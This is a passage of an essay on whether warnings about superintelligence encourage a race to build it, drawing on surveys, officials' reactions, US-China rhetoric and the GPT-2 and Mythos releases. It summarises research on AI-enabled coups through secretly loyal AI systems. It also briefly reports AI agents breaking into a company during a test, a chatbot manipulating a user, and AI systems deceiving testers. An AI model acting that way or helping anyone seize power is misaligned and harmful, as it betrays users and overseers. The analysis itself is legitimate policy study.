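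This method ranks messages against each other, but the survey had no control group that saw no message, so it can't show whether a message works at all. Suppose a message about jobs would lead ten people in a hundred to sign a petition, and a message about extinction would lead five. The extinction message would lose nearly every comparison even though it led people to sign. Making fifteen forced choices on a screen is also quite different from writing to a senator. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk and had already published research favouring jobs and relationships as topics.

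Their explanation is more speculative than their ranking. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate an AI takeover to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects for AI. A simpler possibility is that many people think extinction is unlikely, which the surveys they cite also suggest.

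If warnings about extinction mostly fail to move the public, there is less reason to issue them, but also less reason to withhold them, because they would draw few people into a race to build AGI. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the much-publicized statements of 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news stories in August 2025 about chatbots and suicide.

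How many people notice a warning depends on who gives it and how. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a campaign to recruit popular video makers. The videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own channel drew a little over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Another video maker told an audience in Berkeley that his film about an AI system resorting to blackmail had flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and that ten million people then watched it. Bostrom would call this an evocation hazard if it excited the wrong viewers, but nobody has studied what those viewers wanted afterwards.

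### The missing measurement

None of these experiments gave people a warning about AGI and then measured whether they wanted someone to build it faster. Most of them measured concern, estimates of risk or willingness to act against a harm. Zhang and Dafoe came closest by asking about military investment, and neither of their warnings increased support for it.

Surveys that don't test a message come somewhat closer to the right question. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters how fast AI should progress, with pausing and slowing among the options. The answers can show what people want, but not whether a warning led them to want it.

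The most worrying result comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan, about six military uses of AI. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of military AI, after controlling for how beneficial they thought AI was, how hawkish they were and several other factors. The researchers had expected these people to be more hostile to it.

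Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people see a dangerous technology as one their own country had better have. That is close to Karnofsky's worry, and it appears among ordinary citizens in several countries. There are at least two duller explanations:

- People who think AI is powerful may expect it to do more harm and also to be more useful to an army. Their support would then come from their belief about its power, and the fear would do no work of its own.
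- Some people give high answers to almost any survey question. They would score high on both risk and support whatever they believed.

The first explanation is still a problem for anyone giving a warning, because a warning also raises people's estimate of AI's power. But the six uses included finding safe evacuation routes and studying satellite images, which people can support without wanting AGI. The least popular use in every country was AI that kills without human intervention.

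Researchers could easily design a better experiment. They could split several thousand people into three groups, tell one nothing, tell another that AGI would be decisive, and tell the third that it would be decisive but might escape its makers' control. They would then ask all three whether their government should speed AGI up, slow it down or leave it alone. Comparing the last two groups would show how much the warning about control offsets the effect of hearing that AGI would be decisive.

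Even that would measure only average opinion, while the case for silence concerns the rare listeners who respond by trying to build AGI. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 would try to build AGI without hearing a warning, and that a warning doubles this to 2 in 10,000. An experiment would need more than 200,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the change. So survey experiments can show whether warnings lead voters to favour a race, but not whether they prompt someone like Musk to start an AGI company.

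### Wanting to lead and wanting rules

Most Americans think it is important for their country to lead in AI. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of 3,488 adults thought this extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. In the same survey, 36% thought China was ahead and 12% thought the United States was. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) found that 37% of 2,000 people surveyed in spring 2025 rated the importance of American leadership at ten out of ten.

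RAND also found that people more familiar with AI applications such as ChatGPT rated American leadership as more vital, but were no more worried about China leading. RAND interprets this to mean that they see an opportunity they don't want their country to miss. If so, familiarity with AI may encourage people to compete even when they have no foreign threat in mind. But these people were familiar with AI products, not with arguments about extinction. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers seven countries, found more support for regulating AI among people who knew more about it and among those who saw it as a high risk.

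That paper includes a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between invented policies whose features vary at random, so researchers can tell which features attract support. People in every country surveyed preferred safety to innovation. On average they also preferred international to national regulation, which counts against the assumption that voters will insist on their country acting alone.

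Polls that force a choice point the same way:

- Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of American voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters.
- Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a poll with the result in its title. A coalition of creative organisations that wants rules for AI commissioned it.
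- AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found in June that 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. When the only options were no rules and a temporary ban on more powerful systems, they chose the ban by 63% to 17%.

The wording of the last poll helps explain its large margins. Respondents chose between standards described as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, and an alternative that put all the responsibility on users. Support for banning a local data centre in the same poll also depended on the alternative. It was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards.

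Still, the polls agree well enough to suggest that most Americans would like their country to be ahead in AI but would accept falling behind if the alternative were an unsafe AI industry. They don't hold this view strongly, though. Trippenbach and colleagues note that people asked to list important problems ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A politician who ignores a large majority on a minor issue may not lose many votes, so public opinion is a poor guide to what governments will do.

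### Officials who heard the argument

At first, American officials mostly set aside warnings that AGI might be both powerful and dangerous. They neither raced to build it nor restrained anyone. In October 2016, two years after *Superintelligence* came out, the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which considered the long-term worries about superintelligent AI and concluded that they should have little effect on current policy.

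By 2023 more governments were paying attention to AI. That November, Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They agreed to study the risks together, but none promised to slow AI development.

The best example of a warning that argues for a race is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, where he had worked on controlling superintelligent systems. He wrote it for people in Washington as well as Silicon Valley, and argued roughly as follows:

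1. The trends in computing power and algorithms make AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible.
2. AGI could automate AI research and lead to superintelligence soon afterwards.
3. Superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage.
4. Nobody yet knows how to control such systems reliably, and a rapid intelligence explosion would leave little time to learn.
5. The United States must therefore protect its laboratories from Chinese spies and keep a healthy lead, which would give it time to make the technology safe. The government will end up running the effort in some form.

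Aschenbrenner makes all four claims of a typical warning. He hadn't missed the danger, and he used it as a reason to be far ahead, since a country with a rival two months behind can't stop to fix a safety problem. The argument has a weakness that Grace's games bring out. The lead is useful only if the rival doesn't speed up to close it, and a public call for an American superintelligence project gives the rival a reason to do that. (Aschenbrenner also went on to run an investment fund that bets on AI.)

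In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used the leading recommendation of its annual report to call for a Manhattan Project-like programme to reach AGI first. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch power to sign long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their supplies the highest national priority. The recommendation did not address how to keep control of AGI.

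The commission seems to fit Karnofsky's example of the friend who grasps how powerful AGI could be and rushes to help his own side. Aschenbrenner's essay came out five months earlier, but that doesn't prove it influenced the commission. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI and that countries which are first to exploit a new technology can shift the balance of power. Someone with those views didn't need a warning about extinction to want his own side to reach AGI first.

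Congress didn't set up the programme over the following year. In November 2025 President Trump ordered a "Genesis Mission" to use AI in scientific research. He compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, but its stated purpose was discovery, not AGI. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already declared that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI.

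Other officials dismissed the danger. In Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told a successor to the Bletchley summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. Someone who accepts the second claim but rejects the fourth is exactly the kind of listener assumed in the case for silence. But Vance also had ordinary reasons to promote a large American industry.

### Whether China was racing

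What an official should do can depend on what he believes about China. In Grace's game, a country that puts the chance of destruction at 60% does best by copying its rival, so it has to guess what the rival is doing. If *b* is the chance that the rival is building, then building is worth

−3 × (1 − *b*) − 7 × *b*

and holding back is worth −10 × *b*. Building is better when *b* is above one half. An official who puts the chance at 40% should hold back, and one who puts it at 60% should race, even though both believe the same things about AGI itself. A confident claim that China is racing can therefore start a race without changing anybody's view of the danger.

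Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and that American rhetoric about a race could help bring one about. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* agrees, as of October 2026, that China isn't obviously talking or acting in public as if it were trying to win such a race.

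Public evidence can't rule out a secret programme, which would also look quiet from outside, as Flyorov knew. Chinese companies have been more open than their government, and DeepSeek says it is trying to build AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites an article whose headline begins "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". An American official could reasonably believe that the chance of a Chinese race is well above zero and rising, though the public evidence doesn't support certainty.

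The claim spread in Washington partly because it was useful to people who wanted contracts, looser rules or returns on investments, though some of those who made it believed it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives an example from the Senate, where Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with "European-style regulations".

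Cruz's argument doesn't depend on AGI and would apply equally to batteries or drugs. A senator could make it without having heard of an intelligence explosion. So when politicians talk about an AI race, they may mean competition over market share, military drones or chips. They aren't necessarily repeating a warning about AGI's power and leaving out the danger.

China's best-known turn towards AI also followed a demonstration more than an argument. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat leading Go players in 2016 and 2017, and in July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, has called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". If warnings about AI contributed, they did so indirectly, by helping DeepMind raise money.

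China's response to the American rhetoric has been mixed. Three days after the White House published its plan to win the race, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Such a body might also give China more say over the rules. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds that people in both China and the United States use the race as a reason to avoid regulation, and Transformer reports that the story of a race has distorted debates about governing AI in both countries.

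### September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were telling governments about the danger themselves. What governments did over the next few weeks fits neither frame neatly:

- By 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace, Trump had rejected guardrails on AI. Axios reported it in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*.
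- On 23 September Amodei and Sam Altman briefed the United Nations Security Council. According to the Associated Press, they told it that AI could be a risk to everyone.
- On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with another exchange due by November. Axios covered this in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
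- The next day Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News and the Associated Press reported.
- On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit noted that it is voluntary and that nobody can enforce it in court.

Gizmodo reported on 4 October that Trump had named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

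Trump had clearly accepted that AI would be very powerful. He also accepted some precautions, including one with China, but refused to slow down. Grace's games don't include this combination, because each player either builds or doesn't. A government can race and still take some precautions, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles.

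The value of the insurance depends on details that were still unsettled in early October. An auditor who can report what a company has done wrong but can't stop it from training a system won't prevent much. The incident channel may be more useful, because it could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. A dialogue also gives each government some evidence about whether the other is racing.

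China and the United States described their agreement differently. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term "super intelligence". This is weak evidence of intentions, but a government that wanted to signal a race to superintelligence could easily have done so in this statement.

### What the warnings caused

Warnings, better AI, accidents and money all pushed governments in the same years, so it's hard to tell which of them influenced any particular official. One way to start separating them is to compare periods when only one was present. Between 2014 and 2022, warnings about superintelligence were common, but there was no AI product that most people had used, and governments did very little to either limit AGI or build it. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within two years there had been a summit on catastrophic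 risk and a call for an AGI Manhattan Project.

Critics say that talk of existential risk increased hype and investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT increased investment, and this then made more people worry about the risk. Investment and worry could therefore have risen together even if talk of risk didn't attract the money.

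The warnings may still have had an effect, but only once AI was capable enough for people to act on them. When officials suddenly wanted to understand ChatGPT, they could draw on a decade of writing about superintelligence and on people trained to explain it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously, and that this created a supply of people who went to work in AI companies, think tanks and the federal government. Some of these people probably made officials more cautious, while others, like Aschenbrenner, told officials to hurry.

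Accidents had a more obvious effect in 2026. In July a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the breach. The creation of an incident channel also suggests that somebody expects incidents. But the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies, which became public at the end of September, began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Axios in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*.

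Commercial interests are enough to explain most of the refusal to slow down. By 2026, AI companies were among the largest investors in the American economy, and some were funding political campaigns. The Inquirer describes political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump that accuse "doomers" of impeding American progress. These groups reject the warnings, and money is a sufficient explanation for their support of fast AI development.

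The warnings probably had more influence on the form the precautions took. People worried about AGI had for years routinely proposed outside auditors, proof of control before deployment and talks between rival powers, whereas a government reacting only to the hack of a software company would more naturally have turned to its computer-crime laws. The word "superintelligence" came from the same people. Without them, the United States would probably still have wanted to win, but it would have been less likely to invite China to discuss what happens if nobody wins.

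## Whether the hazard ended once anyone could use capable AI

Until OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, most people who heard that AI was powerful had to take somebody's word for it. Afterwards they could type in a question and judge the answer for themselves. One could argue that this ended the attention hazard:

1. A warning attracts builders only if it raises their opinion of AI's power.
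2. Products, revenues and published test results now do that far better than any essay.
3. A further warning therefore adds almost nothing to the race, and silence prevents almost nothing.
4. A warning can still teach people about the danger, which a product seldom shows.

Karnofsky's friend went to build AI because he understood its power before he understood its danger. If someone like him already knows from using ChatGPT that AI is powerful, anyone warning them today can focus on the danger.

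Suppose, as an invented example, that in 2014 only 50 of 1,000 rich investors had thought of funding AI on a large scale, and that a warning would have persuaded 2% of the other 950, or 19 people, to fund it. If 950 had already thought of it by 2024, the same warning would persuade one.

Investors could also learn that AI matters from the companies' sales figures, even if philosophers stayed silent. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* put Anthropic's latest reported annualized revenue at $30 billion in April 2026 and OpenAI's at $25 billion.

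### When each audience could see for itself

People learned what AI could do at different times, so the argument applies to some audiences much earlier than others.

- Researchers could see it first. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020 and opened it to developers without a waiting list in November 2021. Safety researchers were already working with models much like the one behind ChatGPT before the public had heard of it.
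- A few investors moved early. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, but most large investors changed their plans in 2023, once they had seen how many people wanted the product.
- The public conversation changed within months. An article that OODA Loop carried in 2023 observed that in six months, public talk about AI had gone from chatbots that write funny sea shanties to systems that could cause human extinction.
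- American senators were taking the subject seriously by late 2023. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, attended a Senate forum that year at which Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, began by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday. Bourgon writes in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

Seeing the product wasn't enough to convey the danger to the public. According to *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, early news articles were about copyright and student cheating. It places the turning point at a *New York Times* columnist's disturbing conversation in February 2023 with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and tried to break up his marriage. The best-known warnings from scientists came a few months later.

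The dates also show that the argument leaves out the early backers of AI laboratories. Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk and Sam Altman had all decided to put money or effort into these laboratories by 2015, when they could not have learned from any product what they learned from the warnings.

### People who started speaking

MIRI is the clearest case of a group changing its practice after ChatGPT. It had aimed most of its outreach at technical people, but its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that "our new top priority is broad public communication and policy change". MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop the most advanced AI development.

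Bourgon credits ChatGPT with part of this, but his reason differs from the one in the lapse argument. He writes that developments like its release "seem to have shifted the Overton window in a lot of groups". The Overton window is the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time* had been the magazine's most visited page for a week, and MIRI found the public's reactions more reasonable than it had expected.

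MIRI started speaking because people had become willing to listen. In explaining this, it didn't claim that warnings had stopped attracting people to build AGI. These two changes are easy to confuse because ChatGPT could have caused both, but an official who is more willing to listen may also be more willing to start a programme to build AGI.

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI also asks other people to reconsider their silence. It writes that many who knew about the risk had "largely kept silent about it over the years, or only talked to other insiders", but doesn't discuss why. MIRI especially hopes to reach policy advisers with national security experience, because some of them think carefully about risk. Karnofsky worried that the same group might think mainly about beating other countries.

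In *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, an October 2025 opinion piece in The New York Times, Stephen Witt comes closer to arguing that the hazard has ended. He complains that pessimists such as Yudkowsky and Soares rely on philosophy and sensational fables. "But we don't need fables", he writes, because professionals now measure what AI can do. He reports that GPT-5 could hack into a web server, design novel forms of life and build a simple AI of its own.

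Witt wants to give better evidence of danger, and he may be right that measurements persuade more people than stories do. But his list would also interest technology investors. If published tests have made essays unnecessary as advertisements for AI, it is because the tests also advertise it.

### What a chatbot doesn't show

The weakest part of the lapse argument is the claim that products reveal everything a warning would. A person can use a chatbot every day and regard it as good office software. Using it doesn't show him that superintelligence would let its owner dominate all rivals, or that AI could take over AI research and turn a short lead into a long one.

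MIRI says it doesn't build frightening demonstrations because it thinks the capabilities it fears most can't be demonstrated yet, and that "by the time they can, it will be too late". Likewise, nobody can see the prize, a decisive strategic advantage, in action until somebody has it. Anyone who believes in it before then has to rely on an argument, and warnings supply that argument.

Bostrom's search argument explains how the hazard can move from the choice of technology to the choice of project. Before 2022, a government looking for a powerful technology had to pick AI out of a long list, and a warning helped it choose. ChatGPT made that choice easy, but the government still has to decide what to do with AI. Suppose it can fund two of twenty possible projects, including translation, drones and the automation of AI research. If it chooses at random, it has a 10% chance of funding the automation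 of AI research. If it reads a convincing paper arguing that this project matters more than all the others, the chance may rise to nearly 100%.

There is also more money to redirect. If the world spent $500 billion a year on AI and a warning shifted 0.1% of it towards superintelligence, that would be $500 million, about 13 times what Musk gave OpenAI. A warning can therefore have a large effect on what existing investors pay for, even if it recruits hardly any new ones.

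Some of these newer ideas no longer pose an attention hazard among the people most able to use them, who already know about them. People from OpenAI and Anthropic signed Chan and colleagues' paper on the intelligence explosion, so their companies can't learn from it that automated research might be important. A finance ministry or a smaller company could still learn this from the paper.

### Whether visibility could ever end it

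An attention hazard doesn't end just because an idea becomes public, since by definition it concerns ideas that people may already know. It ends for a listener when paying more attention to the idea would no longer change what he does. The head of an AGI company has probably reached that point with the idea that AGI would be powerful.

The hazard would end for a whole audience only if nearly everyone who could act on the idea were already doing so and kept at it. But attention fades. Witt notes that after GPT-5 launched in August 2025, some people thought AI had plateaued. If a slump made investors give up on AGI, a persuasive essay about its power could bring some of them back. Elections also bring in officials who haven't thought about the subject.

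Familiarity can also make it harder to teach the part of the message that urges caution. *The Lemoine Effect*, from the online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that a chatbot was sentient. It argues that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, that others correctly dismiss it, and that they are used to dismissing it by the time the technology has improved.

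The supplement applies this to signs of danger, such as AI systems that deceived the researchers testing them. People don't have to overcome that habit to believe that AI is profitable. Someone who has used harmless chatbots for years may therefore accept new claims about AI's power more readily than new claims about its danger. If so, ChatGPT made warnings less likely to attract builders, but also less likely to make builders careful.

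### How a small group might seize power

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, contains some of the most specific of the newer ideas. It concerns people who use AI to take over a country. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials to carry out his orders, and they can refuse. The report describes three ways in which advanced AI could weaken that protection:

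- Leaders could replace many of these people with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Somebody could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people then rely on.
- A few people could keep the best systems for planning, weapons development or hacking to themselves.

The report names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt this. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson called it "surprisingly plausible" that a tiny group, possibly one person, could gain extreme control over the technology.

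Warnings about AGI can deter builders because a builder who loses control of it may die with everyone else. Warnings about coups lack this deterrent, since someone who stages a successful coup gets what he wanted. They are closer to the old warnings about anthrax, which described harm to other people.

The report's public summary only indirectly addresses the risk of giving leaders ideas. It suggests that leaders might consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity, so early safeguards could keep that opportunity from arising. It also argues that nobody yet knows who would be in a position to attempt a coup, so even powerful people have reason to support safeguards that bind everyone. This is a good reason to speak early, because that argument weakens once one person has a clear lead and can guess that he would win.

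A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* at LessWrong argued that readers shouldn't attempt a coup themselves. Only one person or a small, tight group can succeed, the chance that it will be you is tiny, and your allies may betray you, so you do better to join everyone else in preventing one. Another reader agreed but thought some leaders don't see this, giving the example of the United States and the Soviet Union, which kept supporting dictators of doubtful loyalty during the Cold War.

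The commenter's argument holds for most readers. If winning would be ten times as good as failing would be bad, a plotter should hold back unless he thinks he has at least a 9% chance of winning. Almost nobody has that chance, but the head of the leading AI company or of a large state might, and the report is about those people.

On the other hand, Lewis and colleagues' rule favours publication here, because the potential attackers are few and sophisticated enough to think of the idea themselves. Publication also helps defenders. A commenter under the summary proposed that laboratories train useful internal models without ever removing their refusals, create unrestricted versions only for particular tests, and delete those versions afterwards. Another commenter thought the subject would be easy to pitch to governments. A president may well want to know how a company could use AI to overthrow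 him, but he would also learn how he could use the same systems himself.

### *AI 2027* and one of its readers

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, tells a story about the next few years month by month. An American company automates its own AI research, China steals one of its models, and the two countries race. The writers said they were aiming for accuracy, not recommending the scenario. They invented the American company to avoid singling out a real one, and they offered prizes for alternative scenarios.

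These choices address part of the hazard, whether or not the writers intended to. In the ending where the race continues, the AI kills humanity, so readers who reach it will probably see the danger to the builders. But in the other ending, the United States slows down, makes its AI obedient and wins, and a small committee controls the result. That ending describes a decisive strategic advantage far more vividly than an academic paper would, and Bostrom would count that vividness as an evocation hazard.

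Vice-President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the story. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. He recognized the danger and left open the possibility of a pause. His answer is close to the middle range of Grace's game, where each side should do what it expects the other to do. One interview can't show whether the scenario led him to think this, and he had been talking about competition with China long before he read it.

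### The charge that warnings are marketing

Many critics of AI warnings don't believe that superintelligence is coming, yet they agree with the advocates of silence that the warnings encourage people to build it. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks that talk of inevitable superintelligence is self-fulfilling. He says investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies that seem to be building the future, and governments put off regulation to avoid holding back their own leading companies. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes his essay at length. A false warning isn't an information hazard under Bostrom's definition, but O'Sullivan describes it attracting builders in the same way.

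Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, put the argument more briefly in Undark in 2023: "Doomsaying is great marketing." He was writing about a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had published that May. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it.

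Calo sees two advantages for companies in warning that AI could end human existence. Worrying about a distant disaster costs them less than dealing with the errors, bias and job losses their products cause now. The warning also suggests that anyone who doesn't adopt such a powerful technology risks being left behind. He expects policymakers to reason the same way about China.

The statement suited this treatment because it named a danger without explaining how it would come about, the kind of message Karnofsky distrusts. *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023) shows how much people could read into it. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, signed the statement but doesn't think AI threatens extinction. He took it to mean that the risk was worth taking seriously without panic, and the headlines about extinction surprised him.

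Calo thinks most of the signatories are sincerely concerned, and that market forces also played a part. One reader replied that perhaps the signatories want people to believe in the danger because they believe in it themselves, and that not everything is about advertising a product.

Decent evidence supports that reader's view. Platformer points out that Musk spoke of "summoning the demon" in 2014 and that Altman wrote about the threat to humanity in 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell. Many of the hundreds of people who signed the 2023 statement were academics with no company to promote. Fear is also bad for business in some ways. In April 2026, according to a criminal complaint, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and threatened to kill everyone at OpenAI's headquarters. Altman then asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric".

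Platformer found this unconvincing from someone who had warned about AI for a decade, and it listed what OpenAI had done when legislators tried to act on those warnings. The company lobbied against a California bill on safety standards and for a weaker AI Act in the European Union. It also backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. (Platformer's columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.) A company can sincerely fear AI and still object to a particular rule, but this record makes OpenAI look less willing to make sacrifices because of that fear.

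### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any piece of text. The company released only a small version and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), citing "concerns about malicious applications" such as mass-produced fake news. Newspapers recast this as a story about an AI too dangerous to release.

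SimiaCryptus' *The Theater of AI Risk* (2025), an essay on a personal website, calls this the beginning of "risk theater" and claims the industry discovered that scarcity and apocalyptic language could attract more investment than technical merit. The timing fits, since Microsoft invested its first $1 billion five months later. But the essay offers no evidence of what OpenAI's leaders intended, and Microsoft had many other reasons to invest.

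OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, asked outside researchers to study the full model, and released it in November. People surveyed by researchers at Cornell University gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. In November, OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The concern was reasonable, but the last model OpenAI held back was only slightly more convincing than one it had already released.

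The secrecy also attracted imitators. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own version and planned to release it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI. In August, after OpenAI had kept the model secret for about six months, two graduate students at Brown University released their own version, which had taken about $50,000 worth of computing.

Governments paid modest attention. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, testified in June at a congressional hearing on fake media. Other researchers took a more lasting lesson from the accompanying paper, which was that language models improved as they got bigger. OpenAI withheld a file that somebody could misuse but drew worldwide attention to the method that led to GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

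### Claude Mythos Preview

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would make available only to a small group of organisations. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company called it "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic claimed the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Entrepreneur Loop's *Is Anthropic's “Too Dangerous to Release” Claim Just Brilliant AI Safety Marketing* compared the case with that of GPT-2 and noted that some of the flaws were nearly thirty years old.

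The claim was much more concrete than the one about GPT-2. A browser flaw either exists or doesn't, whereas nobody could predict how much harm fluent fake news would do. But outsiders couldn't check most of the claim immediately. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* observed that there was still no independent way to verify Anthropic's claims.

Some evidence came later from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's tests can reliably measure. This confirms that the model was very capable, but it doesn't confirm the number of software flaws.

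Governments reacted within days. Platformer links to reports that Vance and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had questioned technology executives about the security of AI models before the release. Officials urged Wall Street banks to test Mythos on their own systems, and British financial regulators hurried to assess the risks. Someone giving a sincere warning would want roughly this response, but it also meant that officials were telling some of the world's richest companies to try Anthropic's product.

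OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic relied on fear, restriction and the belief that a small elite should control AI. Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing and compared it to someone who announces that he has built a bomb and then offers, "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replied to the memo that OpenAI's leaders should stop caricaturing Anthropic when companies urgently needed to cooperate on safety.

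OpenAI had used limited access itself. The Edge Singapore had earlier remarked that OpenAI's policy of licensing its best tools to selected partners suited its commercial interests well. In September 2026, the company restricted the full hacking abilities of its new model to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI had either adopted the marketing it complained about or met the same problem as Anthropic.

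AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Safety Claims for Mythos Preview Face Developer Pushback* reports that some developers attributed the limits on Mythos to the expense of running large models, and thought Anthropic had presented a shortage of computing power as a safety decision. In her memo, Dresser also claimed that Anthropic had failed to buy enough computing power, though she had an interest in saying so.

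*Behold Mythos!* explains that about two months later Anthropic released two nearly identical models at around half the preview's price. Claude Mythos 5 remained restricted, while Claude Fable 5 went on general sale but wouldn't answer questions about security, biology or chemistry, and gave worse answers about building advanced AI. The lower price fits the theory about computing costs, but the refusals fit Anthropic's own account, because a company that had only been short of computers would have had no reason to add them.

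### Telling an advertisement from a warning

A company that wants to advertise and a company that is frightened may publish the same announcement, so its words alone are weak evidence of motive. It helps to look for behaviour that would be expensive for an advertiser:

- It supports rules that would bind the company itself.
- It lets independent testers check the claim and publish the results, including embarrassing ones.
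- It keeps a restriction in place after a rival has released something similar.
- It admits to dangers that make customers less willing to buy.

Suppose you think a company is as likely to be sincere as to be advertising. If 90% of sincere companies and 60% of advertisers would issue a warning, hearing one raises your estimate that the company is sincere from 50% to 60%. If the company then supports a costly law that half of sincere companies but only 5% of advertisers would support, your estimate rises to about 94%. But outsiders don't know what restricting Mythos cost Anthropic. It cost nothing if Anthropic couldn't have served more customers anyway.

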